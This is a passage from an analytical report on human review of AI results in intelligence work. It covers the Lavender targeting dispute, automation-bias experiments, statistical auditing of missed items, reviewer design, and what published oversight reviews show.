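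The analyst also needs the authority to reject the match, and rejecting it must not be harder for her than approving it. Suppose her unit expects 12 reviews an hour, and approval takes one click but rejection requires a 25-minute form. Each rejection then takes as long as five reviews, and she will look slow beside a colleague who approves everything. The agency can fix this by asking for a one-sentence reason for either decision and by not ranking analysts on reviews per hour.

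The agency can test whether reviewers are checking properly by mixing in results it knows are wrong. The share of results they reject doesn't show this on its own, because a rate of one in 1,000 could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers aren't looking. If they approve 45 of 50 planted errors, their low rejection rate isn't evidence that the software is accurate.

### The dispute over Lavender

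The best-known claim that human review was only nominal concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Fortune (2024) reported that the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call had described it in April 2024 as an AI-based system for identifying people to assassinate. According to the passage Longreads (2024) reproduced, officers early in the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

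At 20 seconds per target, an officer could approve 180 an hour, but what the officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Suppose software wrongly listed 100 civilians, 90 of them men. A perfectly accurate check that each target was male would catch ten of the errors and miss the other 90, because it can't show whether a man is a fighter.

The military rejects this account. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups (*Expedient or Reckless?*, Opinio Juris, 2024), and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently (press article archived by the AI Incident Database). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) considers the claim about seconds "likely incorrect". Citing Washington Post reporting, it argues that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli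 commanders had chosen to accept.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the source described his own practice and the military described its rules, which officers might not always follow. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the military's systems. The most useful records would show how long officers spent on each target, what material they opened and how many targets they rejected.

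If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem lies with the people who set the standard. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who accepts such results because a rule requires it isn't showing automation bias, and training him to be more sceptical wouldn't change the rule.

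### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Reviewers who are free to disagree with an automated analysis may still accept too much of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

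In most rounds, the person gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right. In some rounds, the person received no advice.

People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they switched depended on their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more.

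But switching was sometimes the right choice, because the AI was often right. The average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers. For someone that unsure, it is reasonable to follow an extensively tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who takes advice than about who relies on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for factors such as practice scores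 and trust in AI.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been thoroughly tested as for one that hadn't, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. An agency can therefore give reviewers the software's test record on similar material.

It is less clear that military education caused the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets had volunteered, took the survey three years later, and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but the study can't separate the effect of West Point's training from the other ways its students differ from the public.

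Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and call this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of software. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts every round in which the AI was right and the person didn't switch. It seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds in total, which is close to the published count of 516.

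Trusting automated output too much and trusting it too little have both led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected correct output from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues. Simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious of automated output would reduce the first error but might increase the second.

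Neither experiment tested working intelligence analysts, who might do better or worse because their work differs from the experimental task. An analyst may have hours and a large file, which should help, but she may never learn the right answer, whereas the cadets could see it in the picture. The experiments also covered only wrong advice. They could not show what people do when software fails to flag something, because nobody could revise an answer in the rounds without advice.

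### When adding a person lowers accuracy

A careful reviewer can still make the results worse if the software is better at the task than she is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is ten points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of five points.

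Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with newer studies of generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, yielding 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure for 2026 is based on only 171 results, since few of the newer experiments tested the AI by itself. The automated method may also have introduced errors, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the results were similar across two sets of studies with almost no overlap.

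The results behind the averages differ widely. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
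| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. For example, people who can't recognise a fake review have little idea which of the AI's answers to reject.

These findings are relevant to review before release, because people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis. But most participants were not intelligence analysts, and the results varied so much that an average can't predict how one agency's reviewers would perform. The agency should test analysts alone, the software alone and the two together on its own closed cases. If analysts are right 70 per cent of the time, the software 80 and the two together 76, ordinary review is making the results less accurate than the software would be alone.

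It can then try dividing the work between the analyst and the AI instead of duplicating it. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. For the 95 vehicles, the analyst would look for evidence of an exercise instead of recounting them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Part of the loss may come from how people combine a machine's answer with what they already know. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a brigade is deploying, or odds of 1 to 4. An informant then reports a deployment, and she considers such a report four times as likely if the brigade is deploying as if it is not. Her odds become 4 to 4, or a 50 per cent chance.

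She then consults the software, which also rates a deployment as likely. If she treats that as a second report of the same strength, the odds become 16 to 4, a probability of 80 per cent. But if the software relied on the same informant, she has learned nothing from it and should have stayed at 50 per cent.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and calculate when it does harm. In their model, the analyst and the machine each average a set of equally reliable clues from a common pool, and λ is the share of the machine's clues that the analyst already has. She knows how reliable the machine is, but combines its answer with hers as if λ were zero.

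The strength of evidence is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance and rises with the number of clues. Let p be the precision of what was known beforehand, h that of the analyst's evidence and a that of the machine's. The average squared errors are:

- analyst alone: 1/(p + h)
- machine alone: 1/(p + a)
- analyst with the machine: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The λ term is the penalty for shared clues. If fewer than half of the machine's clues are shared, the analyst always does better by consulting it than by working alone. If more than half are shared, consulting it helps only when a is greater than (p + h)(2λ − 1), because a weak machine adds little beyond the shared clues, which she counts twice.

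This table shows which arrangement has the smallest error when p and h are both 1.

| Overlap | Analyst alone is best | Analyst with the machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | a below 1.55 | a above 1.55 |
| 67% | a below 0.68 | a from 0.68 to 1.10 | a above 1.10 |
| 85% | a below 1 | Never | a above 1 |

At an overlap of 85 per cent, the agency should use either the machine or the analyst, whichever is stronger, and not combine them. At lower overlaps, the machine does better alone than with the analyst only if it is clearly the stronger of the two. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better.

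That conclusion depends on the analyst making this mistake. If she correctly accounted for the clues she shares with the machine, adding her evidence to the machine's could never increase the average error. An agency that finds correlation neglect can therefore try to correct it before removing the analyst. The software could list the reports it used and mark those she has already read. She could also give it only the information it lacks, such as a telephone call from an attaché, and let a calculation combine the evidence.

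The model is theoretical and uses no data on real analysts. It also assumes that no clue is deliberately false, whereas an adversary may plant the same false clue where both the analyst and the software will find it. A reviewer who has the same file as the software then gives little protection, however well she does the arithmetic.

### Catastrophic errors and accountability

The experiments and the model both use average error to measure how well review works. An agency cares most about whether reviewers catch the rare error that would start a fight or kill the wrong person, and an average may not show that.

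Suppose software working alone makes 500 ordinary errors in 10,000 results, each doing one unit of harm, and one catastrophic error that does 1,000. Adding human reviewers raises the number of ordinary errors to 600, because the reviewers sometimes wrongly overrule the software, but they have an even chance of stopping the catastrophic error. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the expected harm falls from 1,500 units to 1,100. An experiment with a few hundred trials would probably include no catastrophic error, so it would show only that the reviewers had lowered accuracy.

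Human reviewers need to catch the catastrophic error more than 10 per cent of the time to justify the ordinary errors they add. Whether they would is an empirical question, and an agency shouldn't assume so just because they are experienced.

Accountability is a separate reason for human review, and it applies even if the software is more accurate. But adding a signature doesn't make the review accountable. If an officer has 20 seconds and no file, the person who set that limit has made much of the decision. The record should therefore name both the reviewer and the official who set the time limit and the acceptable error rate.

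### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers have particular trouble with rare errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. When the researchers cut the share of pictures with a target from 50 to 1 per cent, people missed 30 per cent of the targets, up from 7 per cent. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

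Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than losing the ability to tell a target from its surroundings. A leading theory adds that they also have a threshold for when to stop looking. Because they demand more evidence, they usually raise fewer false alarms, so a reviewer who is missing more threats may appear to be getting more accurate.

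Many intelligence analysts work with targets this rare. In the earlier million-item example, nine of the 1,009 flags were genuine. If the laboratory rates applied there, reviewers would miss nearly three of those nine a day instead of fewer than one. An agency that tests its reviewers on a set where half the items are genuine will therefore overestimate how many genuine items they find at work.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Their work resembles an imagery analyst's search for a launcher, so the finding probably applies there too. It is a weaker guide to judging intentions, because the reviewer isn't looking for a known shape and experiments with baggage don't measure how often an analyst misses a deception after a hundred genuine exercises.

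Feedback also complicates the comparison. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards, diseased blood cells and unfamiliar faces in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Analysts seldom learn this so promptly, so they may be less affected, although an analyst whose last 200 referrals came to nothing has received some feedback.

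The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to search more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. Those periods made searchers expect more targets afterwards, but also led to more false alarms.

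An agency could copy this by starting a shift with 20 past images, half of them containing launchers, and then giving analysts the answers. It should keep these images out of the live queue, or at least remove them before release, so that an old launcher doesn't end up in a new report. It should not tell analysts they missed targets that weren't there, as researchers did in some experiments. That can make people report more, but analysts who discovered the trick would have reason to ignore real feedback.

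### Judging first and writing a rival reading

A reviewer can give her own answer before she sees the machine's. This stops the machine's answer from directing her attention and leaves a record of where the two disagree. Amin and colleagues cite 2021 research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance. In both aircraft experiments, every participant answered before seeing the machine's answer, so the results can't show how much the order matters.

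The method takes time. If it lengthens a review from five minutes to eight, 40 hours of work covers 300 results instead of 480. It also doesn't solve the problem of shared evidence and may make it worse. An analyst who forms a view from the informant's report and then finds that the software agrees may take the agreement as confirmation, even if both relied on the same report. She should see the software's list of sources at the same time as its answer.

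Another remedy is to require the reviewer to write down, before approving a result, the best alternative explanation and one observation that would favour it. For the intercept about settling with the driver, she might write that it means "kill him" and propose checking whether the group knows about his arrest. This takes less time than a full independent judgement and suits ambiguous results. It adds little for a face match, where the obvious alternative is always that the face belongs to someone else.

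Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software help less reliably. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from them, but the 2026 analysis associated them with better human performance. Amin and colleagues cite research that found they may even increase overreliance. An agency shouldn't assume that an explanation can replace a rival reading.

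Reviewers who must give an alternative explanation can come to treat it as a formality. If 40 reviews in a row list "possible exercise", the reviewers have probably stopped thinking about alternatives. A colleague can read a few reviews each week and ask whether anyone looked for the observation that would distinguish the two explanations.

### Two reviewers

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of genuine results, both will miss the same result 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) only if their errors are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more or less likely to miss a result when the first has missed it.

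If one reviewer misses a result, a second is usually more likely to miss it too, because some results are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 80 per cent of genuine results are ordinary and each reviewer misses 5 per cent of those, while the other 20 per cent are well disguised and each reviewer misses 80 per cent of them. Each reviewer then misses 20 per cent overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same result 4 per cent of the time. Instead, they both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13 per cent. Nearly all of these are disguised results, which are likely to include the ones an adversary most wants to hide.

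If each reviewer misses a share m and the correlation between their errors is c, both miss a share m² + cm(1 − m). When m is 20 per cent, both miss 8 per cent at a correlation of 0.25 and 12 per cent at 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

The effect also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. This table assumes that their errors are independent and that each reviewer also approves 5 per cent of false results.

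| Rule | Genuine results rejected | False results approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, and either can approve | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, and both must approve | 36% | 0.25% |

Requiring two reviewers to approve a result can therefore nearly double the number of genuine results that the agency rejects. This requirement makes sense before an arrest or an air strike, where acting on a false result is the greater danger. But either reviewer alone should be able to warn the police that someone may be in danger.

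The two reviewers should work separately, as in the EU's two-person check on face matches. Having two people search together did not improve detection in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. The agency should also choose reviewers who know different things, such as a linguist and someone who has followed the group for years. It can measure what the second reviewer adds by giving both the same 200 past results that it knows to be genuine. If each misses 40, and 26 of those are missed by both, the miss rate falls from 20 per cent for one reviewer to 13 per cent for the two combined.

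### Rotation

Rotation moves reviewers to other work before their attention fades. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

If that holds for analysts, shorter search periods should help. But the experiment did not test rotation, and its participants came from the general population. An agency could try 30-minute periods with half its reviewers and compare how many known targets each group finds.

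Rotation should move analysts between tasks during the day rather than between countries every few months. An analyst who alternates between checking imagery and writing still knows what is normal at a base, which a newcomer would not.

These remedies all draw on the same limited staff time, so the agency should choose among them based on which error it most wants to prevent. An ambiguous intercept needs an alternative interpretation and a list of sources. For hundreds of routine imagery flags, one reviewer who takes breaks and practises on known targets may find more than two tired reviewers would.

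## Auditing the threshold and the results nobody reviewed

When an analyst confirms or rejects a flag, the agency learns whether the software was right. Nobody checks the items that the software dismisses, so the agency's records can't show how many were genuine. In the example of a million items a day, analysts find nine genuine items among 1,009 flags, and their records would be the same whether the software had dismissed one genuine item or a thousand.

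To find out, the agency has to examine some of what the software dismissed, run the software on items whose true nature is already known, or work backwards from events that come to light later.

### The accounts of one of Lee Rigby's killers

On 22 May 2013 Michael Adebolajo and Michael Adebowale murdered Fusilier Lee Rigby, a British soldier, in Woolwich, London. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2014), which oversees Britain's intelligence services, found that an internet company's automated system had disabled seven of Adebowale's eleven accounts there, including four for apparent links to terrorism. Nobody at the company then read those accounts or told the authorities about them.

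The most important evidence was in an account the system had left open. In December 2012 Adebowale used it to tell an extremist overseas, in graphic terms, that he wanted to murder a soldier. The account didn't meet the company's criteria for closure, and the system apparently didn't examine what messages said. Adebowale closed the account himself soon afterwards. The company learned of the exchange only when it reviewed all eleven accounts after the murder.

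The committee recommended that companies immediately review any account they close because of possible links to terrorism. Reading only the closed accounts might not have been enough. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, obtained the contents of six of the eleven accounts and, apart from this exchange, found nothing that pointed to an intention to kill. A reviewer would have had to look up the same man's other accounts. An intelligence agency can make that easier by attaching to each referral any results about the same person that its software dismissed.

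When it published its report, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament said there was a "significant possibility" that MI5, the domestic security service, could have prevented the attack if it had seen the exchange. MI5's director general was more cautious, because the service was running hundreds of investigations and nobody could reliably predict how this one would have gone. The case also can't show how often such systems overlook a threat, because nobody has counted the other accounts that the system left open.

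### What a clean sample can rule out

Analysts can look for misses by examining a random sample of dismissed items. In the million-item example, the software dismisses about 999,000 items a day, one of them genuine. Suppose analysts examine 3,000 of these, at five minutes each, and find no misses. This takes 250 hours, more than six days' work for an agency with 40 analyst-hours a day.

Finding no genuine items in the sample is still compatible with about 1,000 misses a day. If a share q of the dismissed items is genuine, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest plausible q is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n. For a sample of 3,000, that is 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 of the 999,000 dismissed items.

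Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that, in drug trials, the rule also applies to subgroups. If 60 of the 3,000 items were in a rare dialect, the upper limit for that dialect is 5 per cent.

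The calculation assumes that analysts recognise every genuine item they examine. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the analysts overlook 30 per cent of genuine items, as people did in the laboratory when targets were rare, the 3,000 items count as only 2,100, and the upper limit rises to about 1,400 misses a day.

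Analysts rarely have time for a larger sample. To rule out ten or more misses in one day with the same confidence, they would have to examine about 259,000 dismissed items, which would take about 21,600 hours.

But the upper limit isn't the most likely number of misses, and an agency that treated it as if it were might shut down good software. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known.

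Suppose that earlier tests leave the agency 99 per cent sure that the software misses one item a day, with a 1 per cent chance that it misses 1,000. A clean sample of 3,000 is almost certain in the first case but has only a 5 per cent chance in the second. A clean sample therefore cuts the chance of the second case from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and the expected number of misses from 11 a day to 1.5. Officials who began with a 20 per cent chance of the second case would still put it at about 1.2 per cent, and might reasonably want another sample.

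### Lessons from searching documents for lawsuits

Lawyers have the same problem when software searches millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines two measures of what the search missed. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that it found, and elusion is the share of the unreviewed documents that are relevant.

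Like overall accuracy, elusion is a poor measure when genuine items are rare, because it stays tiny even if the software misses all of them. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation" on that sample size among lawyers. With 999,000 dismissed items, a margin of two percentage points is about 20,000 items.

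Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, argue that vendors greatly exaggerate how precisely such samples can estimate recall. They say a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. They also object to checkers who know the original decision, comparing them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. An agency should therefore hide the software's score from the analysts who audit it, and mix some flagged items into the sample so that the analysts can't assume every item was dismissed.

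Auditors' mistakes can also greatly distort the result. If they wrongly call one harmless item in 1,000 genuine, a sample of 3,000 will produce about three false discoveries. Scaled up to the day's dismissed items, these would suggest 1,000 misses. At least one other analyst should therefore examine every apparent miss before the agency counts it. Even experts disagree about relevance. Grossman and Cormack say that an expert who reviews a whole collection typically finds only about 65 per cent of the items another expert judges relevant.

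### Sampling near the threshold

Analysts will find more misses for the same effort if they concentrate on items that scored just below the threshold. In the earlier table, lowering the threshold from 0.44 to 0.044 per cent added 991 items a day, of which an average of 0.8 were genuine. About four-fifths of the misses in that example are therefore among the 991 items just below the original threshold.

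Over 30 days there would be about 30,000 such items, 24 of them genuine. Suppose analysts examine 3,000 of them (one in ten) and another 1,000 of the 30 million items with lower scores (one in 30,000). They would expect to find two or three genuine items near the threshold. If they instead spread the sample of 4,000 evenly over all the dismissed items, it would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of containing even one genuine item.

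The agency then has to reweight the sample, because each item examined near the threshold represents ten items and each lower-scoring item represents 30,000. If the analysts find two genuine items near the threshold and none elsewhere, the best estimate is 20 misses in the month. Ignoring the weights and applying the overall rate of two in 4,000 to all 30 million items would give an estimate of 15,000.

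Only two genuine items were found near the threshold, so the true number there could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 70. We can also learn very little from the sample about items with lower scores. Finding one genuine item among them would have added 30,000 to the estimate, and although none was found, there could still be as many as 90,000. Those items may include a well-disguised missile launcher, since a good disguise also lowers the software's score.

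The 4,000 reviews take 333 hours, more than a quarter of the month's review time for an agency with 40 analyst-hours a day. If that agency also leaves 529 flags unread each day, it should sample those first, because they include three genuine items.

### Known test items

An agency can measure detection directly by giving the software items it knows to be genuine and counting how many the software flags. To estimate a detection rate d to within w with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 1.96² × d(1 − d)/w² test items. For a rate of about 90 per cent, a margin of five points requires 139 items and a margin of two points requires 865.

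The agency can use the result to estimate how many genuine items the software missed. Suppose the software flags 270 genuine items in a month. If it detects 90 per cent of them, it missed another 30. At 85 per cent it missed 48, and at 95 per cent 14. This range is much narrower than the one from the sample, and estimating it takes almost no analysts' time once the agency has the test items.

The estimate is right only if the software finds the test items as easily as real ones. If real launchers are better hidden, and the software finds only 60 per cent of them, it missed 180. Images from the software's training data would be too easy, and a launcher pasted into an image of an empty field might leave traces of editing that the software recognises. The agency also needs a separate test set for each kind of target. Ten sets with the same margin of error would take 1,390 items, and an agency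 may not have 139 confirmed examples of a new decoy.

The test should cover the whole chain from collection to release, because losses compound from one stage to the next. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, a keyword search, a software tool and a manual review find 70, 80 and 75 per cent of the relevant material that reaches them, so together they find 42 per cent. In the million-item example, the software flags nine of ten genuine items, analysts have time for six of those nine, and reviewers who reject 20 per cent of genuine results approve about five of the six. An agency that reported only the software's 90 per cent would overlook the later loss of nearly half the genuine items.

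### Tracing later events back

An attack, a defector or an on-site inspection eventually reveals some misses. The agency can then search its records for earlier results about the same people or places and find out at which step it missed them.

| What the records contain | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Change what the agency collects |
| A dismissed item | Check the threshold and the software |
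| A flag that nobody read | Find more analysts or raise its priority |
| A flag that a reviewer rejected | Improve the review |

An agency that blamed the threshold for every failure might send analysts thousands more items without fixing the cause. A lower threshold would not have led analysts to review Adebowale's exchange, for example. GCHQ told the committee that it was highly unlikely to have been able to collect the contents. Even if it had, it would not have selected the exchange for analysis, because neither man was then under active investigation.

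Tracing gives only a rough detection rate. If the software flagged six of ten events discovered later, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. The sample is also biased, because the agency never hears of operations that stayed secret. Hindsight can also make an ordinary message look like an obvious warning, as with the account that OpenAI banned. The agency can reduce this effect by mixing the message with 50 similar ones and asking an analyst who doesn't know the case to pick out any that needed referral.

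Both sampling and tracing require the agency to keep dismissed items for a while, along with their scores, the software version and the threshold in force at the time. The law may limit how long it can keep them, since most of the messages come from people nobody suspects. The Dutch government said in a response published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that its civilian and military intelligence services were building a system that automatically ties data access to the period of each authorisation. An agency with such a system would have to draw its audit sample before the authorisation expires, or obtain separate permission for audits.

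### Five measures and how they mislead

Audits take time, so an agency also needs figures it can watch every week. A reassuring figure can have a bad cause.

| Measure | Reassuring figure | What it may conceal | What to check with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by source and region | Scores match outcomes | Errors in dismissed items, which have no recorded outcomes | Audit samples from below the threshold |
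| Reversal rate, the share of results that reviewers overrule | Low | Reviewers who approve everything | Planted errors |
| Waiting time | Short average | Cases still open, which the average may leave out | The age of the oldest open case |
| Minutes per item | Steady | Hurried review of items that have become harder | Times for the same kind of item |
| Later corrections | Few | Nobody has looked again | How many results the agency rechecked |

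The agency has to check calibration separately for each source and region because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose the software gives a score of 0.7 to 100 results from each of two regions, and 90 are right in one region but only 50 in the other. Overall, 70 per cent are right, so the software appears perfectly calibrated. But the agency will refer too many results from the first region to analysts and accept too many from the second without review.

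Waiting times are easy to misread in a similar way. If 95 cases wait ten minutes and five wait 40 hours, the median is ten minutes and the average just over two hours. A manager who saw only those two figures would not know that five cases had waited 40 hours.

Planted errors can show whether a low reversal rate reflects good software or inattentive reviewers. The agency can also use them to estimate the software's error rate, by dividing the reversal rate by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers overrule 2 per cent of results, the estimate is 2 per cent when they catch every planted error and 20 per cent when they catch only one in ten.

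This works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and reviewers seldom overrule a correct result. As a check, the agency can give 200 approved results to another analyst who doesn't know they were approved. She should find almost no errors if the software is excellent, but if it is poor and the reviewers are inattentive, about 37 of the 200 would be wrong.

### When the world, the software or the adversary changes

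A threshold can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose a crisis makes genuine items ten times as common. An item that had a 0.1 per cent chance of being genuine now has about a 1 per cent chance, well above the 0.44 per cent limit for referral, but the software may keep giving it the same score and dismissing it. When analysts have outside reasons to think a threat has grown, they should recalculate the probabilities without waiting for enough confirmed cases to prove it.

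Software updates carry a different risk because they can change which items are flagged without changing how many. Suppose a new version flags 1,009 items a day, as many as the old one, but 500 of them are items the old version would have dismissed. It must then dismiss 500 that the old version would have flagged, and a manager watching only the number of flags would miss the change. Before switching, the agency should run both versions on the same day's items and have analysts read the ones on which they disagree, beginning with those that only the old version flagged. It should do the same after changes to a sensor or a translation system earlier in the chain.

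Adversaries can adapt to the threshold or overload the analysts with items to review. Those who learn what the software ignores can change their behaviour to match. Randomly sampling dismissed items makes this tactic less reliable, because adversaries can't know which ones an analyst will read. But if analysts read one in ten, each dismissed item still has a nine in ten chance of going unread.

Flooding works even when the software is accurate. Suppose 4,000 extra harmless items a day trigger flags, and analysts have time for 480. If they choose at random, they will see about one of the nine genuine items instead of the four they would see otherwise. Choosing the highest scores helps only if the extra items score lower than the genuine ones. The agency can limit the harm by reserving some review time for each source, so that a flood from one can't use up all of it. It should also have an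 analyst review any sudden rise in flags, because it may be a deliberate attempt to hide something else.

### What outside reviews have published

Published reviews don't yet show how often intelligence software misses genuine items. In September 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a joint review of how effectively NGA had integrated its Maven targeting system (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, 2024). The review was finished in February 2026, but it is classified and the office offers no redacted version (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). The office, now also called the Department of War OIG, lists one recommendation, which is also classified and still open (Department of War OIG, 2026). In June the office began checking progress on this and earlier recommendations (DoW Office of Inspector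 General, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026).

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, which covers all the US intelligence agencies, completed five audits and inspections between October 2025 and March 2026 and had 12 under way. Its unclassified *Semiannual Report* (2026) names no project that examines the accuracy of AI analysis, although it describes one only as an inspection of a "sensitive" programme. The office also complained that it lacks direct technical access to most records held outside ODNI and often has to obtain them through the organisations it is examining. This would be a serious weakness in an audit of misses, because the organisation under audit could influence which dismissed items the auditors saw.

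Dutch overseers have published more, but about a different problem. Many of their findings on bulk datasets concerned data management and who had access to what, and the services have agreed to extend their system logs, according to a government letter in the official gazette, the Officiële bekendmakingen. Another letter, published by the Eerste Kamer, says the oversight committee was ready from October 2025 for the full use of a temporary law on the services' powers, except for automated analysis of data from bulk interception. Canada's review agency, NSIRA, may eventually provide more. In October 2025 it began its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), for which it can see classified material but not cabinet confidences.

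For now, an agency can't take a miss rate from these reviews, so it has to measure its own. It should also let its overseer sample the dismissed items without going through the unit that runs the software.

### Who may move the threshold

The rules for moving a threshold can differ by direction. The head of a shift could be allowed to lower it immediately for a few days, since this sends more results to people, as long as analysts have time for the extra work. Raising it sends fewer results to people, and the agency may never learn what it missed, so the official who approves changes to voluntary referrals should also decide whether to raise the threshold.

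In the earlier table, raising the lower limit from 0.44 to 4.2 per cent would save 81 analyst-hours a day but miss six more genuine items. A proposal to change the limit should show the official both figures, because one that mentioned only the saving would be easy to approve. It should also include a recent audit sample, the results on test items for each important source, and a date on which the change lapses unless someone renews it.

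The agency must choose the sample size and the pass mark before it tests a new threshold. Lewis and colleagues show that people who keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good enough can overestimate how much they have found. In their example, every document in a large collection is relevant and the goal is to find half of them. Reviewers who stop when they reach the fifth of ten documents randomly chosen in advance will, on average, have found only about 45 per cent of the collection. Similarly, a bad threshold with a 10 per cent chance of passing each test has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts.

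### When to suspend automatic dismissal

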